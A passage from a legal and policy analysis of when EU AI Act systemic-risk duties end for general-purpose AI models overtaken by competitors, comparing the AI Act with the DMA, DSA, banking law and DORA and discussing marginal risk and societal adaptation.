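EU administrative law offers a more promising route for some providers. In *Inpesca v Commission* (2001), a dispute over fisheries aid, the court now called the General Court held that an institution must re-examine a final decision if a request relies on substantial new facts. A fact is substantial if it could significantly change the legal position the decision rested on. In paragraph 36 of the Guidelines, the European Commission commits to handling rebuttals in line with "established principles of EU law", which should include this one.

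A provider whose rebuttal failed could rely on models that competitors have released since the rejection. These are clearly new facts, but it is less clear that they are substantial. They could change the Commission's answer if the law requires a continuous comparison with the frontier, but not if it only requires a comparison at notification. The provider would therefore have to show that the comparison is continuous before its new benchmark scores mattered.

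In the example, OpenAI has no decision to reopen. It could still write to the Commission, and Article 41 of the EU Charter entitles it to an answer, which need not involve a re-examination. It would also struggle to sue the Commission for failure to act, because it would first have to show that the Commission had a duty to act.

Oddly, a company that made a weak rebuttal and lost may have a better claim to a later review than one that correctly accepted that its model was at the frontier. A provider notifying the Commission of a leading model could try to avoid this problem by asking it to set a date for reviewing the model's status. The Commission does not have to agree, but asking takes little effort.

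### Removal from the official list

A model above the line has systemic-risk status from the moment it meets the condition, even if the Commission never adds it to the list of such models that Article 52(6) requires. Removal from the list therefore probably doesn't end the duties by itself.

Removal from the list would still be valuable to a provider, because EU law protects a company's legitimate expectations when an institution has given it precise assurances. If the Commission took GPT-5 off its list and explained that competitors had overtaken the model, the Commission would struggle to fine OpenAI for then dropping the extra measures.

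The Commission doesn't appear to have published the list yet, so there is no public record of any model leaving it. If the first edition omits older models that were at the frontier when their providers presumably notified the Commission, the Commission may believe that their status can end. But an omission would be weak evidence of this, because the Commission could also leave a model out to protect trade secrets or other confidential information under Article 52(6).

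### A higher threshold, or withdrawal from the market

If the Commission raised the threshold above a model's training compute, the presumption would no longer apply to that model, and there would be little other reason to keep an overtaken model in the class. That would probably be the clearest way for a model to leave it, but a provider can't raise the threshold itself.

A provider can withdraw its model, which for a closed model means ending access through its own apps and programming interface, through cloud services, and through any copies on customers' own infrastructure. The provider also has to consider its internal use, because under paragraph 53 of the Guidelines, the European Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. OpenAI could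 stop selling GPT-5 to the public and still have duties for it if, for example, an essential part of another product depended on it.

Restricting the model to existing customers would not end the duties, because supplying those customers still counts as making the model available. Full withdrawal is the surest way to end the duties that is within the provider's control, but it is expensive if many businesses have built products on the model. A provider with loyal customers may find it cheaper to keep selling an old model and comply with the lighter version of the duties.

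### What each duty requires of an older model

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) bases its safety chapter on the principle that the depth of a provider's work should be proportionate to the risks. The table applies the Code's measures to an older model. The last column is partly an inference, because the Code doesn't specify when a model's lifecycle ends.

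| Duty | Older model still on the market | Closed model withdrawn from all use |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Continues, mostly with lighter tests | Stops |
| Risk mitigation | Continues for as long as people use the model | Stops |
| Incident reporting | Continues in full | Continues for incidents that happened during use |
| Cybersecurity | Stops if a more capable open-weight model exists | Otherwise continues until the provider securely deletes the weights |
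| Documentation | Routine updates usually stop | The provider keeps its records for the required period |

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places the model on the market. Afterwards it can use lighter, often automated tests at trigger points it has chosen, such as fixed intervals. It must update the full assessment if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Samwald and colleagues give new tools, wider use, serious incidents and better evaluation methods as examples. Because better evaluation methods count, a provider may have to reassess an old model that hasn't changed.

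The duty to mitigate risks continues as a model ages. Under the Code, a signatory may keep offering a model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict access, or withdraw or recall the model. An old safeguard may also stop working as people find ways around it, and the provider then has to do more work on the model than it did the year before.

The main document a signatory sends to the AI Office is the Model Report, which explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The signatory must update the report every six months if the model is among its own most capable on the market. Because the comparison is only with the signatory's other models, OpenAI could stop the routine updates for GPT-5 once it had several better models on sale, while a small developer whose best model is two years behind the frontier would still have to provide them. Even for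 its top models, a signatory can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and available tools haven't changed since the last report.

Incident-reporting deadlines are the same for a three-year-old model as for a new one. A signatory has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

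Cybersecurity duties can end entirely, because the Code exempts a model from its security measures if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is probably because a thief gains little from stealing a model weaker than a free one. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored seven points higher than GPT-5 in July 2026, so OpenAI could claim the exemption for GPT-5 by then, eleven months after its release.

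This exemption is the closest the Code comes to automatic lapse, because a competitor's release can end a commitment without any decision by the AI Office. But the Code doesn't specify whether the open-weight model has to be better in every field, and GPT-5 might still be ahead in one. The Code also can't remove the Article 55 duty to protect the model adequately. Samwald and colleagues recognise that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

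Signatories must keep technical records for at least ten years after they place a model on the market. They must keep incident records for at least five years from the incident or the date of the record, whichever is later. Withdrawing the model doesn't shorten either period.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code reduces several duties further for a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". A signatory may use a reference model that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or a newer one that has passed a full risk assessment, provided the AI Office has received the newer model's report. The signatory must know the reference model well, and there must be no other good reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable.

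The signatory then compares the two models for each systemic risk. The older model qualifies if:

- the signatory doesn't foresee a materially different way in which it could cause that harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences;
- it has no known differences, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

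If a model qualifies as similarly safe for a given risk, the signatory doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory also doesn't have to update its Model Report every six months. Signatories normally have to publish summaries of their Model Reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk, but not for a similarly safe model. The signatory still has to write the report, run its own tests and report incidents.

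The talk *The EU Code of Practice* illustrates the rule with Anthropic's three model sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller two, most of its work will be on Opus. The speaker says "very few specific things" remain for the smaller models, which slightly understates the duties that stay in place.

An overtaken model will often pass the benchmark test easily, because its provider has newer models with higher scores. Its safeguards are a bigger problem. If the newer model resists attempts to bypass its restrictions and the older one doesn't, the older one may be more dangerous in practice despite its lower scores. OpenAI could improve its position by applying its current filters to GPT-5 as well.

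The easier treatment can also end. If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the signatory has six months to find another one or to complete all the work it had skipped. A provider that uses one reference model for several old models could therefore have to do several full assessments at once.

The drafters also suggested reducing the duties further than the Code does. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they explain that they wrote the chapter assuming only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They wanted the Commission to publish enforcement priorities that apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. An overtaken model would then formally stay in the class, but its provider could expect little enforcement.

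The current Code gives such a provider less help than this. It says that a systemic risk is essentially one specific to high-impact capabilities, among other characteristics, and an overtaken model arguably lacks those capabilities. But signatories must always consider four risks, including cyber offence and loss of control, all of which the Commission also named when enforcement began. A provider can conclude that its old model presents little danger in these areas, but it can't skip the assessment just because the model is old.

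### Llama 3.1 405B in August 2027

Llama 3.1 405B will be three years old on 2 August 2027, the deadline for legacy models. The European Commission applies that deadline to a legacy model's entire lifecycle in paragraph 109 of the Guidelines, so any later version Meta made from the same pre-training run presumably has until then as well.

Meta may not need any of these uncertain ways to end its duties. If it hasn't notified the Commission yet, it can still attach an ordinary rebuttal to its notification and compare Llama with the frontier on that date. Anyone can download Llama and check its scores, so the evidence would be unusually easy to verify. Meta would do well to file several months before the deadline, so the Commission has time to decide before Meta has to comply.

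Even a successful rebuttal would not give Meta the open-source exemptions from the ordinary duties. Llama's weights are public, but its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta. The Commission gives limits based on the number of users as an example of what disqualifies a licence from being free and open-source.

If Meta doesn't contest the classification, or loses, it has to make a 2024 model comply with the extra duties. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, so it can't use the reductions the Code offers signatories. It would have to justify its own measures, and the European Commission suggests comparing them with the Code in a gap analysis. The Code is therefore still the most useful guide to what the AI Office would expect.

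The Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, and Llama went on the market in July 2024. The most sensible reading is that Meta should complete one by August 2027. Under the Guidelines, providers of legacy models don't have to retrain them or make them unlearn data where this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. But the Commission ties this exemption to the copyright policy and the summary of training content, so Meta shouldn't assume that it also covers safety measures.

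#### Weights that cannot be recalled

Meta released Llama's weights to the public, so withdrawing the model would be a much less reliable way to end its duties than it would be for OpenAI. Meta can delete its download pages and stop hosting the model, but it can't delete other people's copies, even if the Commission orders a recall. Under the Code, monitoring continues until the "retirement of the model from being made available on the market". Samwald and colleagues don't specify whether a model has retired if its developer has stopped offering it but other websites still do. They also define "use" to include use by others, and Meta could hardly prove that everyone else had stopped using Llama.

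The European Commission's view is that someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold and far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. One of the Commission's reasons for the limit is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large changes would affect the risks. This implies that Meta can foresee the effects of smaller changes, so its risk assessment should cover versions that users have fine-tuned to remove the safeguards.

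The duties change for a released model in some fairly surprising ways:

- Evaluation becomes harder. The Code expects testers to match what a malicious user could do, and a malicious user of Llama can retrain it without Meta's knowledge.
- Mitigation becomes much weaker. Filters on Meta's own service don't affect copies elsewhere, and a safer new version doesn't replace the old one. Meta could still offer filtering tools to companies that run the model.
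- Incident reporting continues, but depends on what Meta can find out. The Code suggests watching public forums, software repositories and known malware. Reporting deadlines run from the day when Meta learns of its model's involvement.
- Security measures for the weights stopped being useful on the day of release, and the Code does not require them after that.
- Ten years of technical records would take Meta to July 2034.

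Meta's best argument for doing relatively little is that Llama adds almost no risk now that people can download much stronger models. The Code accepts this reasoning for cybersecurity. For the other duties, the Code supports it only indirectly, by including the capabilities of other models on the market among the information a signatory can use to analyse a risk. The AI Office could object that if every provider of an open-weight model made this argument, hardly anyone would be responsible for the older models still in use. That objection is fair, but it would not justify spending as much effort on Llama as on a frontier model.

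### The reading with the best support

For a model that its provider notified and never contested, the best reading is that the extra duties continue until the Commission agrees that the model has left the class, unless the provider first withdraws it from all use. The Commission should be able to agree when a provider shows that competitors have clearly overtaken the model. This reading is consistent with how an accepted rebuttal works and with a definition that moves with the frontier. It also avoids having each provider decide for itself how far behind a model must fall before the duties end.

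This reading's weakest point is that no article gives the provider a right to such a decision. Article 51(2) creates a presumption, which a provider should be able to disprove. But if the Commission ignores the request, a provider in OpenAI's position has no clear procedure for disproving it, however far behind its model has fallen. A company facing a fine could argue with some force that legislators did not intend the presumption to become impossible to challenge once the provider has notified the Commission.

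## How other EU laws review and withdraw a designation

The AI Act gives the provider of a presumed model no clear way to obtain a later decision on its status. The EU usually handles this differently when it gives extra duties to companies because of their size or importance. In four comparable regimes, an authority has to look at the status again at regular intervals or end it when certain facts change:

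- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers "gatekeepers", large companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers.
- The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives extra duties to very large online platforms and search engines.
- Banking law requires systemically important banks to hold more capital.
- The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) puts the financial sector's most important technology suppliers under EU oversight.

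### Who has to look again, and when

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) is the closest parallel because it also uses a rebuttable presumption. Under Article 3(2), a company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it has an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service that had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years. A company that disagrees can send its arguments with its notification, under Article 3(5).

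Under Article 4, the Commission may reconsider, amend or repeal a designation "at any moment", on request or on its own initiative, if the facts have changed substantially or if the decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. At least every three years, it must also review whether each gatekeeper still meets the requirements. If it finds that the facts have changed, it must adopt a new decision confirming, amending or repealing the old one. A gatekeeper's duties continue during the review. For the first six gatekeepers, the three years ended in September 2026.

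The DSA uses a single threshold of 45 million monthly users, about 10% of the EU's population. Article 33(5), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, provides that the Commission "shall terminate the designation" if a service stays below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. The Commission therefore can't keep a platform designated just because it still seems risky. Ending the designation requires a Commission decision, and the extra duties end four months after the Commission notifies the provider. Platforms must publish their user numbers every six months, so fairly recent evidence is always available.

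In banking, Article 131 of the Capital Requirements Directive requires national authorities to review their lists of systemically important banks every year. For the global list, they score each bank on indicators such as total exposures and cross-border claims. The score on each indicator is a share:

share = the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample

The authorities take a weighted average of these shares, and a bank is on the global list if its score is at least 130 basis points (1.3%). A bank can therefore drop off the list while it is growing. Suppose a bank has exposures of €2 trillion in a sample of €100 trillion, or 200 basis points on that indicator. If it grows to €2.2 trillion while the sample grows to €180 trillion, its share falls to 122 basis points. The Financial Stability Board, which publishes the global list every November, dropped the Italian bank UniCredit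 in 2023. Supervisors can also use their judgement to list a bank with a lower score.

DORA also uses a yearly list. The three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets choose the critical suppliers, and Article 31(9), reproduced in Advisera's *Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers*, requires them to update the list every year. The first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies. HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* reports that the authorities took their data from the registers of supplier contracts that financial firms must keep. A supplier has six weeks to respond to the assessment before the authorities designate it, but doesn't have to disprove a presumption.

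| Regime | Trigger | Who can start a review | Interval | Burden of proof | Is exit automatic? | When duties stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMA | Company size and number of users | The company or the Commission | At least every 3 years | The company must rebut the presumption; the Commission must carry out the periodic review | No | When the Commission repeals the designation |
| DSA | 45 million monthly users | The Commission; a platform can ask | User numbers every 6 months | The platform reports its numbers and the Commission checks them | No, but the Commission must end the designation after a year below the line | Four months after notice of the decision |
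| Banking law | Score relative to other banks | The supervisor | Every year | The supervisor calculates the score | No | When the supervisor's new decision takes effect |
| DORA | Importance to financial firms | The supervisory authorities | Every year | The authorities assess; the supplier can respond | No | Presumably when the supplier leaves the list |
| AI Act, designated on Annex XIII criteria | Overall assessment | The provider, after 6 months | None | The provider must give new reasons | No | Presumably when the Commission lifts the designation |
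| AI Act, presumed | More than 10^25 FLOP | The provider, at notification | None | The provider | No | No express rule after an uncontested notification |

No regime in the table lets a company decide for itself that it is no longer covered. This somewhat weakens the argument that a model's status under the AI Act lapses as soon as the model falls behind. But the other four regimes, which require a decision to end coverage, also require the authority to make that decision or at least to look at the facts again.

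### How Facebook Marketplace left

Facebook Marketplace was the first service to lose its designation under the DMA, as Crofts and Hirst (2025) reported in *Meta's Marketplace to drop off EU list of 'gatekeeper' services*. The Commission had designated it on 5 September 2023 as a service through which businesses reach customers. Five weeks earlier, Meta had limited the number of listings each user could publish, so the Commission could no longer use that number to identify business users. It based the designation on data for the previous three years instead.

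In March 2024, Meta asked the Commission to reconsider Marketplace's designation. Marketplace left the list more than 13 months later, on 23 April 2025, according to the European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal*. A spokesperson quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission expects "limited" impact following cancellation of Meta's designation as gatekeeper* (2026) said it was removed because it no longer had enough business users to reach the threshold. The Commission announced the decision a couple of weeks before a court hearing on the original designation, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's Second DMA Compliance Workshop*. Article 4(1) sets no deadline for answering a request, so even a regime with a proper review procedure can be slow.

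The withdrawal didn't end the court case. On 3 June 2026, the General Court of the European Union annulled the 2023 designation of Marketplace and upheld that of Messenger. The court's press release, *Digital Markets Act* (2026), gives two reasons for the annulment: the Commission had made a legal error by relying only on the three-year data without considering the July changes, and it had failed to explain how those changes affected its conclusion. The judgment could be appealed on points of law.

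A provider contesting its status under the AI Act could use the first reason. The court assesses a decision on the facts at the time the Commission adopts it, whereas the Guidelines compare a model with the frontier at notification. Suppose the Commission takes nine months to decide on a rebuttal, and competitors release several much better models in the meantime. The provider could argue that ignoring those models is the same error as ignoring Meta's changes. The Commission would probably answer that later releases don't matter because the notification date is part of the legal test. That is reasonable, but the date is explicit only in the Guidelines, which are not binding.

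### How Stripchat left

Stripchat, a pornographic streaming site, is the only service to have left the DSA's list. The European Commission's overview of designated platforms, updated on 6 November 2026, shows 29 designations since 2023 and this one termination.

The Commission designated Stripchat in December 2023 and ended the designation on 27 May 2025. Stripchat had asked for this, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content* (2025), and the Commission confirmed that the site had been below 45 million users for a full year. The extra duties that came with designation ended four months later. Stripchat still has the general duties of an online platform, including protecting minors, and the Cypriot regulator now supervises it.

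The Commission opened proceedings against Stripchat for suspected breaches on the same day it ended the site's designation. It issued preliminary findings in March 2026, about six months after the extra duties stopped. Leaving the list evidently doesn't protect a company from an investigation into what it did before. Brandstätter (2025) reported that Stripchat's operator asked EU judges in November 2025 to annul the original designation, arguing that new user data showed the site should never have been on the list.

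Reporting a low number hasn't been enough to get other sites off the list. heise's *Digital Services Act* reported that Pornhub, XVideos and Stripchat had published user numbers below the threshold, but Pornhub and XVideos are still listed. For Pornhub, the Commission gives its own finding of more than 45 million users instead of a figure from the company. Biometric Update's *Adult content sites maneuver to escape VLOP designation under EU's DSA* reports that Pornhub still argues the Commission should not have designated it.

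An AI provider would find some of the evidence easier to produce than a website does, because outsiders can run benchmarks on a model but can't reliably count a website's visitors. The legal test would be harder, because nobody has defined how many index points below the leader a model must be to count as behind the frontier, whereas everyone in the Pornhub dispute agrees that the threshold is 45 million users.

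### What it takes to rebut a presumption

ByteDance tried to rebut the DMA's presumption for TikTok in 2023. The Commission rejected its arguments without a detailed investigation, and the General Court upheld the decision in *Bytedance v Commission* in July 2024. The judgment is the best available guide to how a court might read the similar test in the AI Act.

The company has to produce the evidence, and its arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question. The court derived this standard from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in Article 3(5). It rejected ByteDance's argument that doubts or prima facie evidence should be enough to open an investigation, but it also held that a company does not have to disprove the presumption conclusively.

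The court was more generous about the type of evidence, allowing non-numerical arguments against the DMA's numerical thresholds as long as they relate directly to the presumption. The recitals exclude economic arguments about market definition or the efficiency of the company's conduct. The court also rejected a reading of the recitals that would have allowed only the number of years above the threshold as evidence against one of the presumptions. That reading would have made the presumption impossible to rebut, contrary to Article 3(5).

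The Guidelines already accept benchmark results as evidence against the AI Act's presumption, and the judgment would make it hard for the Commission to narrow what it accepts. A provider could also use this part of the judgment to argue that it must have some way to contest the presumption later. That goes further than the court did, because ByteDance had sent its arguments on time.

The General Court of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024), the press release on the case, summarises why the arguments failed. ByteDance had argued that:

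- its market value came mostly from China and its EU turnover was low;
- TikTok was smaller than Facebook and Instagram, and many of its users also used other networks;
- TikTok was a challenger whose position Meta and Alphabet had successfully contested with copies of its main features.

The court relied largely on TikTok's growth to answer the last two points. TikTok had quickly reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram, and its position had strengthened despite the competing products. It had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the threshold.

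This is less of a problem than it first appears for a provider that wants to argue that competitors have overtaken its model, because the two laws set different tests. Several services can be important gateways at the same time, so TikTok could be one even though Facebook was twice as large. The AI Act's test is whether a model matches the most advanced models, so the main issue is how far it is behind the leaders. A model's position also normally gets worse with time, while TikTok's was improving.

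Unlike ByteDance, some companies have persuaded the Commission that services meeting the thresholds were not important gateways. In September 2023, the Commission accepted this without an investigation for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser. In February 2024, after investigations of about five months, it accepted the same for Apple's iMessage and for Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service. Microsoft's argument for Bing relied largely on Bing's small share of searches compared with Google's. The Bing decision is probably the closest precedent for a model that is above a fixed line but far behind the leader. Its value is limited because the court confirmed in the ByteDance case that the Commission must assess each case individually and isn't bound by its earlier decisions about other companies.

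### The same words with a different effect

Whoever drafted the AI Act's rebuttal clause evidently had the DMA open. Both laws allow "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" that, "exceptionally", a company or model above the line doesn't belong in the class. The Guidelines then add three more phrases from the DMA that Article 52 of the AI Act doesn't contain:

| Phrase | Use in the DMA | Use in the AI Act Guidelines |
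|---|---|---|
| Arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption | Article 3(5): the Commission may open an investigation | Paragraph 37: the Commission considers this when it decides on a rebuttal |
| Substantial change in the facts | Article 4(1)(a): a reason to reconsider, amend or repeal a designation | A reason to reopen an accepted rebuttal |
| Incomplete, incorrect or misleading information | Article 4(1)(b): a reason to reconsider, amend or repeal a designation | A reason to reopen an accepted rebuttal, if the information was substantially so |

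Under the DMA, a company that manifestly calls the presumption into question may get an investigation, but it can still lose. In some decisions, according to ByteDance, the Commission had accepted arguments immediately only if they "clearly and comprehensively" showed that a company didn't meet the requirements. The AI Act has no investigation stage, so it isn't obvious whether the Guidelines mean the level that can lead to an investigation or the one needed for immediate acceptance.

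A provider could argue that meeting the "manifestly" test should be enough for the Commission to accept its rebuttal. The ByteDance judgment helps the provider a little, because the court stressed that the legislature had set the standard of proof in the DMA, whereas in the AI Act "manifestly" comes only from the Guidelines. But the court also based its high standard partly on the word "exceptionally", which Article 52 also contains.

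The other two phrases are more one-sided in the Guidelines than in the DMA. Under Article 4(1) of the DMA, a company can use a substantial change in the facts to leave the list, as Meta did with Marketplace. Under the Guidelines, such a change can only count against a provider, by reopening a rebuttal the Commission has accepted.

The DMA refers to "the circumstances in which the relevant core platform service operates", which easily covers what competitors are doing, whereas the AI Act refers to the model's "specific characteristics". If the provider of an overtaken model bases its argument on the DMA, the Commission will probably point out this difference.

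### The missing review duty and exit rule

The AI Act does not require periodic review of each model's status, and it has no exit rule for models that entered the class through the compute presumption. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to keep its list of systemic-risk models up to date, but comparison with the DMA makes it difficult to read this as a duty to review each model. Article 4(3) of the DMA also requires an up-to-date list, yet Article 4(2) adds a separate duty to review each gatekeeper. That duty would be largely unnecessary if keeping a list current already meant checking everyone on it. This is only an argument by analogy, and a court would interpret the AI Act primarily in its own context.

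The AI Act's drafters borrowed from Article 3(5) of the DMA but not from Article 4. A court might infer that they deliberately left out a general review, or that they didn't think about presumed models that fall behind. The second seems more likely to be what happened, since legislators could easily have assumed that updates to the threshold would deal with older models. But courts are usually reluctant to add a procedure that legislators left out.

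Without new legislation, the Commission could commit in the Guidelines to reviewing every model on its list once a year, much as banking supervisors do, and to telling the provider the result. This wouldn't give providers a right to leave the class, but they would at least know when to send their evidence.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A model's training compute can't fall the way user numbers and balance sheets can, so the DSA's exit rule would not help AI providers if legislators copied it word for word. A useful exit rule would have to measure something else, such as how the model's capabilities compare with those of leading models.

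Meta's Marketplace and Stripchat also lost their designations because Marketplace had fewer business users and Stripchat had fewer visitors, whereas a model can fall behind the frontier without changing. The comparison therefore works best for a model that the Commission has designated because of its reach. Annex XIII uses the same figure as the DMA, 10,000 business users. But the DMA counts only businesses that were active during the year, so Marketplace's number could fall, while on a literal reading of Annex XIII a model's number never does.

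The waiting periods would also suit AI models poorly. The DSA requires a platform to stay below 45 million users for a full year because user numbers fluctuate, and a platform near the line could otherwise move in and out of the class every few months. A model that has fallen well behind the frontier rarely catches up unless its provider trains it further, so there is less reason to wait. The DMA's three years before a compulsory review would be much too long. At the recent rate of 14 index points a year, a model at the frontier when designated would be about 42 points behind by that review.

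Banking law best handles a comparison that changes over time, because it scores each bank relative to the others. The same method applied to training compute would lower an old model's score every time a competitor finished a larger run. But banking supervisors can calculate these scores because large banks report the same indicators every year in the same format. AI developers have no common reporting like this, so the Commission would have to compare models using outside estimates, public benchmarks and whatever each provider chose to put in its notification.

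## Whether an overtaken model still needs the duties

A bank's share of the financial system is a fairly good guide to how much damage its failure would do. An overtaken AI model can still do everything it could before, so its distance from the frontier is a much weaker guide to harm. But supervising the old model may protect nobody if anyone can download a better one for free.

Which of these facts matters more depends largely on what the overtaken model is compared with.

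### Absolute and marginal risk

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, distinguish absolute risk, the total amount of risk, from marginal risk, which is a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk under a baseline

The baseline might be a world without AI models, the models available in 2023, or a competitor's current model. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1% a year without AI models and 3% once five equally capable models are available to everyone. Any one of the five would add 2 percentage points compared with a world without AI models, but nothing compared with a world that already has the other four, because an attacker who loses access to one model can switch to another. All five providers can therefore truthfully say that their own model adds no risk to a world with the other four,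 even though the five models together have tripled the risk.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found that developers don't always specify which comparison they are making. The essay *Marginal Risk is BS* objects that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should naively be at least a tenth of the total. That calculation gives an average share, whereas the marginal risk in the example above is zero. But the essay is right that small marginal risks can hide a large total.

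Arguments for keeping the duties on an overtaken model mostly rely on its absolute risk, or on the risk it adds compared with a world without AI, while arguments for dropping them rely on the risk it adds to a world that already has today's best models.

### What stays the same when a better model appears

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing should watch the frontier, but one that worries about a novice engineering smallpox should watch for models that can help with that, because the amount of help a novice needs doesn't grow when a better model comes out.

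Developers define dangerous capabilities in much the same way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that companies have converged in biology on "non-expert uplift", which is how much a model's specialised knowledge and troubleshooting would help someone without expertise. The Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also requires signatories to define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do.

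A model doesn't drop back below such a threshold when competitors overtake it. Williams and colleagues recount that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while still working out whether the model had definitively crossed the threshold that required them. Claude Opus 4 has since fallen well behind the leading models, but that doesn't help determine whether it crossed the threshold.

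Tests in chemistry and biology give some evidence that models well behind the frontier can still be very capable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models with human experts on open-ended questions in both fields. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first reached the expert baseline in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. A leading model from 2024 could therefore be far behind today and still answer these questions about as well as someone with a PhD. To make a weapon, though, an attacker also has to obtain materials and equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from text.

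An old model's risk can also increase. If a price cut brings it more users, accidents such as harmful health advice are likely to become more common. Better tools or further fine-tuning can make it more capable. Toner says a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, but doesn't give a measured example.

Developers can't recall released weights and are unlikely to recover stolen ones. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that one person can remove a model's safeguards and pass the altered copy to many others. There is evidence of harm from older open models in a different field. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) describes how people fine-tuned image generators, some small enough to run on a phone, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. It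 concludes that people will keep misusing the released models even if future ones have robust safeguards. However, training those generators almost certainly took far less than 10^25 FLOP, so the extra duties would not have applied to them.

### When a stronger model is free to download

An attacker who can choose between models will usually prefer the stronger one. This is the main argument for dropping the duties, and developers already use a version of it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than that competitor.

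Meta's February 2025 framework went further. A model meets its "critical" threshold only if the harmful scenario would not occur without that model. Llama 3.1 405B could hardly meet that test today. Williams and colleagues found that at least six developers, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, consider their competitors' models in some way, though Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Most developers' thresholds are therefore absolute, but their response to crossing one can depend on what others have released.

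The argument works only if attackers can use the stronger model. Suppose two closed models overtake a third, and both have much better safeguards against misuse. The third may then be the most capable model that a criminal can misuse, so its marginal risk could be high even though it is no longer at the frontier. For misuse, the important date is when a stronger model without effective safeguards becomes available, which can be months after closed models overtake the old one.

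According to Williams and colleagues, a developer that wants to lower its safeguards because of a competitor has to show that the other model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that the total risk won't meaningfully increase. The first two are difficult to show for a closed model but much easier for an open-weight one, because the developer can download it and run the tests. The third remains difficult even then, because someone might combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than they could with either alone.

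Williams and colleagues also worry that safety standards could erode, either suddenly when one developer defects or gradually through many small increases in risk. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison works well for accidents, because one airline's poor record doesn't make another's flights safer. It is weaker for deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one suitable model and will ignore the others.

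Concentrating on the frontier would also give specialists more time to evaluate new models. The Code considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier, partly to avoid burdening other open developers. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops the GLM models and so has an interest in light rules. But the drafters of the Code's safety chapter also favour concentrating on frontier risks, and they have no such obvious interest.

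### Whether defenders have used the time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability without changing who has access to it. It divides adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and repairing the damage. For example, a company worried about AI-written phishing emails can make its staff's contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, and plant false documents so that a thief can't be sure what is genuine.

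Bernardi and colleagues argue that controls on an absolute level of capability become less practical over time. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. By then, a rule based on GPT-3's abilities would have covered many small developers, and it might eventually have covered individuals. Bernardi and colleagues think controls based on relative performance may remain feasible for longer, but only if society adapts as well.

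Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this period, governments could help power companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Toner does not want to restrict access to a dangerous capability indefinitely, because the capability keeps getting cheaper and the restrictions would have to become increasingly invasive.

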